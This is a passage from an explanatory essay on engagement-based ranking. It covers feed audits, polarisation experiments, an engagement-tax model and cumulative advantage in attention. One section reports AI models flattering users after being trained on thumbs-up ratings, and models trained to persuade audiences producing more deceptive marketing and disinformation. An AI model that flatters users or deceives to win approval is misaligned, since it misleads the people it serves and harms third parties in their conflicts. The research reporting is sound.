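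Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. On this measure, they rated the engagement feed 0.06 SD higher than the chronological feed across all tweets, but 0.18 SD lower for political tweets.

These effects are modest and come from one platform at one time. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they judged tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. People also choose whom to follow partly from what the algorithm has already shown them, so the chronological feed is not a perfectly neutral baseline, and the comparison could understate the algorithm's effect. But the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and ratings of the tweets by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

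In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X about their values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with their feeds. The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to clash with them. Replies may explain the mismatch. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn most from them, and people often replied to posts they objected to. In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East), the researchers report that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which they think is because Democrats objected more to what they replied to. The study is observational and did not vary the weight given to replies, so their role is an inference,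 although Bier's remarks support it.

Changing the reply weight is unlikely to do much about misinformation, however. Li and Gao treat replies as thoughtful responses and likes as reflexive ones. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 election, they compared tweets with the same total engagement and found that replies made up 33.0% of engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sources, and 46.4% for high-credibility sources. But when they simulated X's algorithm, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility tweets, and sometimes widened it, because enough predicted likes can still make up for missing replies. A rule that held a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap, although it still counts insulting replies as thoughtful ones.

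### The defence from demand

Platforms can reply that a feed reflects what people want and that critics are really complaining about the public's taste. There is evidence for this. Research on YouTube found that people often reach extreme channels through their own subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through the recommender. Twitter's internal experiments showed that people spend more time on the engagement feed than on the chronological one.

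The audit weakly supports the defence for the feed as a whole, where users had a very small preference (0.06 SD) for the algorithm's tweets. It contradicts the defence on politics, where people said they wanted the algorithm's selections less than a plain list of recent tweets. They were not just giving the respectable answer about algorithms, since they preferred the algorithm's tweets overall when answering the same question. Some may still have claimed to dislike fights they secretly enjoy.

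Another way to test the defence is to change the ranking and see whether people leave. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigning 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their usual feeds or receive one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, about what one would expect if the existing feeds already suited people. On X it rose by 0.32 minutes a day, so X's usual ranking was evidently not even maximising use. However, users given the alternatives reported slightly fewer positive experiences across the three platforms.

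In an exploratory part of the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built a new feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better, since this test had only about twenty per person and half of those came from the engagement ranking.

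Even so, the result separates two costs that critics tend to conflate. Ranking by what users say they want should reduce the internality, the cost users impose on themselves, such as time they regret spending. It does much less to protect people whom those users enjoy seeing insulted. The defence that users want this content may be accurate, but it doesn't address whether the content harms other people.

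### AI models that aim to please

Companies that train AI assistants can ask users to rate each answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Rating an answer takes more thought than clicking on a post, but people like to hear that they are right. A model trained on their approval can learn to tell them so, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release,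 standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its launch tests and released the update.

As in the ten-hour example from the previous section, but on a smaller scale, the measure improved while something it left out got worse. The company could see the damage and had reason to repair it, since the flattery was embarrassing and users mocked it in public. Subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

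Competing for an audience can also make language models less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

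The percentages are relative, so a large one can describe a rise from a low starting point. The audiences were also language models playing the part of people. They could not later discover a lie and stop buying, so the experiment leaves out the reputational penalty that restrains some real sellers. Still, it establishes that rewarding whatever persuades the audience can produce more deception without anyone asking for it.

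Sycophancy can create an externality as well as an internality, because bad advice about a quarrel affects both the other person and the user who liked the advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship.

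The friend or relative on the other side of that conflict took no part in the conversation and gets no compensation, so the cost to them is external in the strict sense. The experiments measured participants' stated intentions and did not check whether they later reconciled. A user's approval rating would not reflect the cost to the other person. Participants judged the sycophantic answers to be of higher quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

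OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The experiments of Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also return because the model took their side.

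## Does engagement-based ranking polarise people?

In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement-based ranking showed people angrier and more partisan posts than a chronological feed did. Studies disagree about whether such posts change the people who read them, partly because researchers use "polarisation" to mean at least three different things.

Ideological extremity is how far a person's views lie from the political centre. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale, such as one from very liberal to very conservative. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. American researchers mostly measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), so a Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. Perceived polarisation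 is how extreme or hostile people believe the two sides to be, which may be very inaccurate.

The three can change independently. A feed full of the other party's most extreme members could convince a moderate that her opponents are dangerous and make her dislike them, without changing her own opinion about taxes. Some studies measure none of the three and instead record what people click on, which is evidence about polarisation only if what people read changes their attitudes.

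### How likes and shares can favour the extremes

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models what happens when a platform ranks news by popularity and counts some actions more than others. People in the model want to learn the true value of something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, which is represented as a point on a line. Each person starts with a rough opinion, and each article has a position on the same line. Opinions and articles both follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most are close to it.

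Users arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. The user sees a ranked list. She can tell from the headlines which side each article is on, but not how extreme it is.
2. She clicks on one article. Those near the top of the list attract more clicks, and most users prefer articles from their own side.
3. After reading, she may like or share the article, but only if its position is close to her own. The further her opinion is from the centre, the more likely she is to be someone who likes and shares things at all.
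4. The platform adds 1 to the article's popularity for the click and a further $\eta$ if she liked or shared it. It then re-sorts the list for the next user.

The third step drives the result. In the simplest version of the model, a person whose opinion is $z$ standard deviations from the centre is a sharer with probability

$$p(z) = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}.$$

The table combines this with the bell curve of opinions.

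| Distance from the centre (SD) | People there, for every 1,000 at the centre | Chance of being a sharer | Number of sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 882 | 12% | 104 |
| 1 | 607 | 39% | 239 |
| 1.5 | 325 | 68% | 219 |
| 2 | 135 | 86% | 117 |

Sharers are most common about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the centre, because the people at the centre, though most numerous, share nothing, and few people are far enough out to share readily. The curve of sharers therefore has two peaks, while the curve of people has one.

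Each reader adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further $\eta$. If a fraction $\mu$ of readers like or share the article, the average reader adds $1 + \eta\mu$. Suppose that 5% of readers share a moderate article and 15% share a more extreme one. With $\eta = 0$, a reader adds 1 to the popularity of either. With $\eta = 10$, the average reader adds 1.5 to the moderate article and 2.5 to the extreme one, and with $\eta = 100$, 6 and 16. The extreme article rises in the ranking, more people click on it because it is higher up, and some of them share it too.

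Germano and colleagues prove that raising $\eta$ increases total engagement, misinformation and the distance between what left-leaning and right-leaning users read. Engagement rises because extreme articles reach the people most inclined to share them. The paper defines misinformation as the average distance between the truth and what people read. The proof assumes that an article's average rank is a linear function of its popularity, and the simulations support this. When $\eta$ went from 0 to 100 in a simulation, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 and the left-right distance from 1.8 to 2.8. Nobody in the model intends to mislead anyone, and the platform's ranking does not take politics into account.

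Any harm in the model is an external cost. A user who likes an extreme article affects other people only if likes count towards the ranking. Her like then changes what strangers see, and neither she nor the platform bears any resulting harm.

The result depends heavily on who shares. If everyone is equally likely to share, people in the middle dominate because there are so many of them, and the same rise in $\eta$ cuts misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and the left-right distance from 1.8 to 1.3. The two-humped pattern looks realistic for political news, though. Germano and colleagues cite data on 10 million American Facebook users, whose shares of political and national news were concentrated at both ends of the spectrum, while their shares of sport and entertainment were not. The same ranking weight could therefore be harmful for political news but not for sport or entertainment.

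Two other assumptions are harder to defend. The model assumes the truth lies halfway between left and right, so any article far from the centre counts as misinformation. When the truth lies well to one side, as it may on whether a vaccine works, raising $\eta$ can bring readers closer to it, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The paper also proves that people will read more extreme articles, but only assumes that their opinions move towards what they read.

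### A tax on likes and shares

Germano and colleagues propose a Pigouvian remedy, an "engagement tax" that the platform pays on every like or share. Write $E(\eta)$ for total engagement, $H(\eta)$ for the number of likes and shares, and $\tau$ for the tax on each. The platform then chooses $\eta$ to maximise

$$E(\eta) - \tau H(\eta).$$

A higher tax makes a large $\eta$ less attractive to the company, and a smaller $\eta$ reduces misinformation and polarisation. The regulator only has to count likes and shares, without deciding which posts are false, banning any feature or writing the company's algorithm.

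In the model as written, however, the tax works more like a switch than a dial. Every user clicks on exactly one article, so the number of clicks is fixed at $N$, the number of users, whatever the ranking. Total engagement is therefore $N + H(\eta)$, and the platform's payoff is

$$N + (1 - \tau)H(\eta).$$

If the tax is less than 1, the value of a click, the platform still gains from every extra share and will make $\eta$ as large as it can. If the tax is more than 1, the platform loses on every share and will set $\eta$ to zero. Germano and colleagues describe a gradual response, but that would need something the model lacks, such as each extra share becoming worth less to the platform as their number grows.

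A flat tax would also charge a platform as much for a like on a birthday photo as for a share of a political attack. Germano and colleagues suggest higher rates for subjects such as politics and health, but then somebody has to classify posts by subject. That is easier than judging whether posts are true, but people could still dispute the classifications. The platform might also respond to the tax by personalising more. In an extended model, the platform can give each side its own list, based mainly on what that side clicks and shares. This raises engagement and polarisation and leaves misinformation about the same, so a regulator might have to limit both the weight on shares and the degree of personalisation.

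### The loop with real readers

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, built a small news site to test whether people behave as the model assumes (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2026). In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw lists of ten articles on four topics: immigration, vaccination, climate change and gender policies. The articles in each list covered the same event, appeared in random order and were labelled by political leaning. Participants clicked on one article from each list and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

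Moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%, so it would get roughly twice as many clicks at the top of the list as at the bottom. People also favoured articles that matched their own leaning. Those with strongly left or right views said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else. The model depends on this pattern but assumes a much stronger version of it. In its simplest form, people at the exact centre never share anything.

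In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. Half of the lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. The other half added 100 points for a like or share and kept separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users. Under the second system, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist articles. Centrist users' clicks did not change significantly. On the shared lists, centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 out of 10. On the lists for right-leaning users, their average rank fell to 5.5, while far-right articles averaged 3.2.

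So the feedback loop can occur with real people. But the experiment introduced personalisation and the reward for sharing together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In simulations based on the participants' behaviour, D'Ignazi and colleagues found that personalisation had the stronger effect on both extremity and polarisation. If that holds on real platforms, the engagement tax targets the reward for sharing, which is the smaller cause.

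The results are also less statistically secure than they would be with 1,534 independent participants, because each participant's click influenced the next participant's list and there were only three lists for each combination of topic and ranking system. The effects also varied by topic. The extremity of what people read did not rise significantly for climate change, and the left-right distance did not rise for gender policies. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read and did not test whether it changed their opinions.

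### Surveys before and after Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 resembled a large rise in $\eta$, because it gave comments and reshares far more weight. Germano and colleagues looked for its effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared the change in a group exposed to the new ranking with the change in a less exposed group. The difference measures the effect of the new ranking if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

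The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews conducted by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. People in the exposed group named the internet as one of their main sources for forming political opinions. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves on the left, the right or the extremes, rather than the centre, centre-left or centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points more in the exposed group than among other respondents, depending on the statistical controls.

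Affective polarisation also rose more in the internet group, by about 0.12 standard deviations with the fullest controls. (The paper's text gives 0.9, but its table implies 0.12.) The measure was indirect because it used people's stated chances of voting for each party, not their feelings about it.

In the United States, Germano and colleagues compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using 11,234 responses to six Pew Research Center surveys between 2016 and 2019. Before the change, 19% of respondents called themselves very liberal or very conservative. This share then rose by 4.4 to 7.3 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. The surveys had no suitable questions for measuring affective polarisation.

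An extra 7 points on a base of 19% would be a remarkably large effect for one change to a ranking formula, and other explanations are possible. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, which about 60% of Italians used at the time, so the internet group only roughly represents Facebook's users. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the gap in extremity became significant only around the third month after Facebook's change. The result holds without the data from January to March, but the campaign may have had a lasting effect on people who followed it online.

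The American comparison has only three surveys from before the change, too few to establish that the two groups had been moving in parallel. Facebook users started out 2 to 5 points less likely than the others to hold strong views, so part of the rise may be catching up. Without the surveys from 2016, an election year, the estimate stays about the same but is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Facebook also increased personalisation in the same update, so even a perfect comparison could not separate its effect from that of the weight on shares.

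If angrier Facebook posts influenced newspapers and television, people in the comparison groups were exposed as well, and the estimates are too low. The surveys also have an advantage over every experiment on the subject, because Facebook changed the ranking for all its users at once.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 American presidential election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment replaced the engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The other three removed reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that none of the four had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

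The first two experiments changed what people saw and did. According to Germano and colleagues, people with the engagement-based feed spent more time on the platform and liked more posts than those with the chronological feed. They also saw more from like-minded sources and less from moderate or mixed ones. Removing reshares reduced the time people spent, their total clicks and their clicks on partisan news. These results fit the model. After three months, however, neither change had affected how people felt about the two parties. An experiment that switched users of X between its algorithmic and chronological feeds also found no change in affective polarisation.

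These are the most direct tests of whether engagement-based ranking polarises people, because they compare it with a feed that does not rank by engagement. They support the claim that ranking changes what people read, but count against the claim that a few months of such reading makes people noticeably more hostile to the other side.

### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

In a more targeted experiment, published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange X feeds on users' own computers, without the company's help. The extension identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. Moving these posts down for ten days narrowed the gap on the feeling thermometer by about 2.1 degrees. Moving them up increased affective polarisation, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the result.

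Stray and colleagues used the same technique in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, their six-month trial of alternative feeds. The trial ran around the 2024 election, and 2,729 of its 9,386 participants kept their usual feeds as a control group. Their feeds passed through the researchers' server with the same delay as everyone else's, so slower loading cannot explain the differences between the groups.

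| Ranking | What it changed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significantly |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | 0.042 SD lower |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Lower, but not significantly |
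| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats | Lower, but not significantly |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets with varied politics | 0.044 SD lower |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations lower than in the control group, and the thermometer gap was 1.5 degrees narrower. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, so not everyone would count all of the change as an improvement.

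General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People's estimates of how much violence the other side would support, the trial's closest measure of perceived polarisation, did not change significantly either. Germano and colleagues had predicted that rewarding shares would make both sides look more extreme than they are, but did not test this.

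Users reported a slight drop in positive experiences, 0.038 standard deviations on an index, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant drop in the index, so reducing polarisation does not have to make users' experience worse.

An effect this small could be due to chance. The trial had ten main outcomes. If none of them had changed and all were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% significance threshold. The effect was in the same direction for all five rankings, but Stray and colleagues compared them with a single control group, so a chance change in that group would have shifted all five results together. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that some groups dropped out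 more than others. A one-question survey shown in people's feeds found no significant effects, possibly because few people answered it.

The main reason to believe the result is that other trials found something similar. Piccardi's experiment found an effect of 2.1 degrees, and an earlier one by Levy (2021), which asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, narrowed the gap by 0.96 degrees. The three experiments used different methods and all found reductions of about one to two degrees, which is fairly good evidence that what people see in a feed has a small effect on how they feel about the other party.

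Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have larger effects, averaging 5.4 degrees in a recent review of experiments. But most of these were one-off exercises, and it is unclear how long their effects last or how anyone could offer them to millions of people. A company, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to every user and leave it running.

### Bridging-based ranking

Three of the five rankings drew on bridging-based ranking, which favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree. In the most literal version, Diverse Approval, a language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. The post's bridging score was the lower of the two, and a post needed at least a 3 to qualify.

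Suppose one post scores 5 with Republicans and 1 with Democrats, while another scores 3 with both. A ranking based on total approval would treat them alike, since each totals 6. Their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so only the second post qualifies, because high approval from one side cannot make up for low approval from the other. Community Notes, the system on X that adds users' corrections to misleading posts, relies on a similar principle but uses ratings from real people.

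The trial provides only weak evidence that bridging itself reduces polarisation. Neither Diverse Approval nor the ranking that only promoted constructive qualities reduced polarisation significantly. The ranking that also demoted toxic posts did, but its effect was not significantly different from that of the version without the demotion, so the trial cannot show which part caused the reduction. Add News did as well as any other ranking without using a bridging score. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X.

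These results may understate what bridging could do. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check the language model's scores against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats, so some of the posts may have appealed to neither group. Much of the case for bridging is also that it would change what people write, because attacks on the other side would no longer reach a large audience, but a trial with a few thousand readers gives writers no reason to change what they write.

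### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the experiments changed different things. The 2020 trials removed a feature of the existing feed, such as the ranking or the reshares, but a chronological feed still contains whatever angry posts a person's contacts write. Piccardi and Stray and their colleagues changed the content directly, by demoting hostile posts or adding better ones. Both sets of results can be right. Engagement-based ranking may add too little hostility to a feed to change people's feelings much, while a ranking designed to remove hostility may change them more.

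If this explanation is right, the later trials show that companies could run less polarising feeds, but not that engagement-based ranking polarises people more than chronological ranking would. The explanation remains untested because none of the trials compared engagement-based, chronological and hostility-reducing feeds together.

The length of the trials is a weaker explanation. Three months may be too short for a ranking to change long-standing feelings about politics, and the Italian surveys suggest a delay of about that length. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in ten days, so a short trial can change feelings if it alters the feed sharply enough. Ordinary ranking could still have an effect over years, and no experiment has lasted long enough to find out. The election season doesn't explain the difference, because Stray and colleagues also ran their trial during a presidential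 campaign.

A more serious possibility is that the effects appear only when everyone's feed changes. In an experiment, a participant's friends keep their usual feeds, so they post and share as before. If the whole platform changed, she would also see posts from friends whose own feeds had made them calmer or angrier. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefit of better rankings, since less polarised people share less polarising posts. D'Ignazi and colleagues reproduced part of this process in their experiment, where each participant's choices changed the next participant's list, but they measured only clicks.

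The Italian survey provides the only population-wide evidence here on feelings. Its estimate of 0.12 standard deviations is more than four times the pooled effect that Stray and colleagues found, though the two measures differ. The gap could mean that population-wide changes have larger effects, but it could also mean that the Italian election inflated the estimate.

Ranking may also influence what creators post. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that Facebook's 2018 formula gave publishers a reason to make divisive posts. The field experiments could not detect such an effect, because they reordered posts that people had written for the existing system. Testing for it would probably require a platform to change its ranking for whole countries or language communities but not others.

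The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is small enough that a trial can miss it and correctly report no significant change. The browser extension used by Stray and colleagues worked only on computers, while most social media use takes place on phones, so participants saw the new rankings for only part of the time they spent on social media. Applying the rankings on phones too might have a larger effect.

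All of these studies surveyed or observed people who use the platforms or follow politics online. The woman in the earlier example, who has no account but lives among neighbours with angrier feeds, would be harmed only if those neighbours began treating her differently. Researchers have mostly measured users' feelings. In the 2024 trial, the outcomes closest to how users might treat an opponent were empathy and support for violence, and neither changed.

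## Hierarchy in attention and in decision-making

Engagement-based ranking may change whose posts people see, even if it barely changes how they feel about politics. Critics say that optimisation concentrates attention on a few accounts and, inside organisations, decision-making among a few people. Both would be hierarchies, meaning lasting, self-reinforcing inequalities in visibility or decision-making power.

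An account is part of a hierarchy of attention if it gets more views because it already has more, so a lasting gap can open between two equally good accounts. A hierarchy of decisions forms when whoever sets the objective starts making choices that people directly involved used to make, whether or not that person knows more. Not every inequality is a hierarchy in this sense. For example, a surgeon may have more patients than her colleagues because she is better, and she would lose them if her hands began to shake.

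Skill and self-reinforcement usually both help accounts reach the top, because good work often attracts early attention, which then attracts more. In principle, one could separate the two effects by rerunning history several times. Skill would be a good explanation only if the same accounts came out on top every time.

### How equal articles end up unequal

Suppose a news site lists two equally good articles and each visitor clicks on one. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that people click more on articles higher up a list, so suppose the top article is twice as likely to get the click. The site puts the article with more clicks on top and picks the order at random when the two are tied.

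The first click puts one article ahead by one. From then on, the leader gets each new click with probability 2/3. Let $r$ be the chance that it ever loses a lead of one. Either the next click goes to the other article, or the lead grows to two and the leader has to lose a lead of one twice:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}r^2.$$

The applicable solution is $r = 1/2$, so half the time the first article to get a click stays ahead for good. The other half of the time, the articles draw level, and each then has an even chance of ending up permanently ahead. The article with the first click therefore ends up permanently ahead with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In the long run, the article that stays ahead gets two-thirds of the clicks. This process is called cumulative advantage.

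Quality still affects how many clicks an article gets. Suppose article A is 50% more appealing than article B, so that it would get three clicks for every two on B if position made no difference. The table gives the long-run share of clicks.

| | Random order for each visitor | More-clicked article on top |
|---|---|---|
| Equally appealing | 50% each | 67% for one of them, with even odds as to which |
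| A more appealing | 59% for A | 75% for A in about four runs out of five, 43% in the fifth |

The 59% is inequality that reflects quality. Ranking by clicks usually exaggerates this inequality, but about one time in five it permanently puts the worse article ahead.

*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility of Content and Creators* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show how unequal visibility can become when there are many posts. For 60 simulated days, 1,000 users wrote posts and reacted to posts picked at random from a feed of ten, so no post was better than any other. The simulation measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.

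The Gini coefficient for how often posts appeared in feeds was 0.68 when feeds showed the newest posts first and 0.99 when they ranked posts by total reactions, counting dislikes as much as likes. Under the reaction ranking, fewer than 2% of posts appeared in anyone's feed, and about half of the users who posted were never seen. A post's reactions in its first ten hours almost perfectly predicted how much exposure it would get later.

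Other algorithms did not have this effect. One that recommended posts liked by people with similar tastes showed almost every post to somebody. Morini and colleagues warn that real systems of this kind often favour popular items, because they learn from data in which some items are already hits.

Under plain popularity ranking, having many connections did not help a user, so luck determined who got the most views. When the feed instead took 60% of its posts from accounts each user followed and ranked them by popularity, every user who posted got some exposure, but the extra views went to those who already had the most connections.

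### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several versions of the same music market with real people. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

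The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's download counts. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

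Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment. The change from a grid to a column may explain part of the increase, but the result fits the idea that ranking by popularity strengthens cumulative advantage.

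This is strong evidence that cumulative advantage occurs among people as well as in models, but it does not show how large the effect is on a commercial platform. Salganik and colleagues suspected it is larger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to the influence of other people's choices. The experiment also measured "quality" only by what these participants liked when they could not see what others had chosen.

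When a band loses listeners to a luckier band, the loss is real but hard to call an external cost, because the other band gains those listeners, much as railways gained business that canals lost. The case for an external cost is stronger when the accounts at the top influence politics, because people who never use the platform have to live with the results.

### Who reaches the top

In *Can few lines of code change Society?* (2023), Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi studied whether engagement-based ranking gives more influence to hostile people. They built a simulated Twitter and used French political tweets from autumn 2021 to estimate how often people post, how readily they share views unlike their own and how strongly they prefer negative messages. A recommender then learned to predict which messages each simulated user would share, and showed those first. One version based its predictions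 on the messages' negativity, another on their popularity, and a third on both.

After two simulated months, users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common in the top 1% of users by retweets per tweet as in the whole population. Everyone in the top 1% had posted at least one negative message.

Chavalarias and colleagues call the most negative users "toxic", but their software measured only whether a message was negative, and an angry complaint about hospital waiting times could count as negative. A bigger problem for the causal claim is that the chronological feed also over-represented these users. People in the model stop more often at negative messages in any feed, so the doubling combines their preference with any effect of the recommender. The two versions of the recommender that took negativity into account did produce the greatest over-representation. The figure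 also comes from an artificial network of 25,000 users, with habits based on real data but initial follower links that were not.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, make the stronger claim that elites form even without a recommendation algorithm. They used a language model to simulate 500 users, with personal details drawn from an American election survey. The users could post about news stories, repost and follow one another. By the end, the top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and the Gini coefficient for followers was 0.83. If users had chosen whom to follow at random, it would have been about 0.2.

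However, the standard version did contain a simple engagement algorithm. Half of each timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half was strangers' posts with a lot of reposts. When Larooij and Törnberg showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, although the average user still had about seven.

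The simulation therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's. An elite can form without engagement-based ranking, since 0.51 is still far above what chance would produce. This is probably because reposts introduce popular users to new people, some of whom then follow them. But engagement-based ranking made this elite much more dominant.

Larooij and Törnberg tested five other changes. Hiding follower and repost counts did little to reduce inequality, whereas showing counts in the Music Lab was enough to increase it. The two results are compatible if the simulated feed, which still favoured popular posts, concentrated attention on them as visible counts did on popular songs. Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality, but by less than chronological order did.

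None of the changes clearly made attention more equal while also improving who received it. The link between having extreme views and having more followers was weak, but the chronological feed strengthened it. A bridging algorithm, which promoted posts showing empathy and reasoning, weakened that link but concentrated attention slightly more, because a small set of high-scoring posts got most of the exposure.

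All this is evidence about language models simulating people. The models were trained on a lot of text about social media and may reproduce what it describes. Two other models gave similar results, but they were probably trained on similar text.

### Suggestions about whom to follow

Platforms also suggest accounts to follow, which affects what people see long afterwards. Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on July 30, 2010, and gave it to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after it. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster, while those with more than 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. Small accounts thus gained followers faster than before but got a smaller share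 of all new follows.

The feature mostly suggested accounts followed by people the user already followed. Su and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this system, an account with 100 times as many followers as another appears in suggestions about 100 times as often. Without suggestions, the larger account would gain new followers less than 100 times as fast as the smaller one, so the feature favoured the most popular accounts. Users were also much more likely to accept a suggestion if the account was popular.

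The study had no comparison group, but it is good evidence that a recommender made a real network more unequal, because the jump was sudden and Twitter launched no other major product at the time. The study may also understate the long-run effect. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions could reduce inequality in connections at first and make it substantially worse later. Some of the effect remained after the suggestions stopped.

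Other researchers have studied how such systems affect minorities, meaning any smaller group in a network, such as women in a mostly male profession. The effect depends largely on homophily, the tendency to connect with people like oneself. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, applied Twitter's method and PageRank, which scores accounts by the links they receive, to simulated networks. The minority's share of the top ranks was smaller than its share of the network when majority members mostly followed each other, and larger when they mostly followed the minority. A longer shortlist seldom helped, because a group scarce in the top 5% usually remained scarce much further down.

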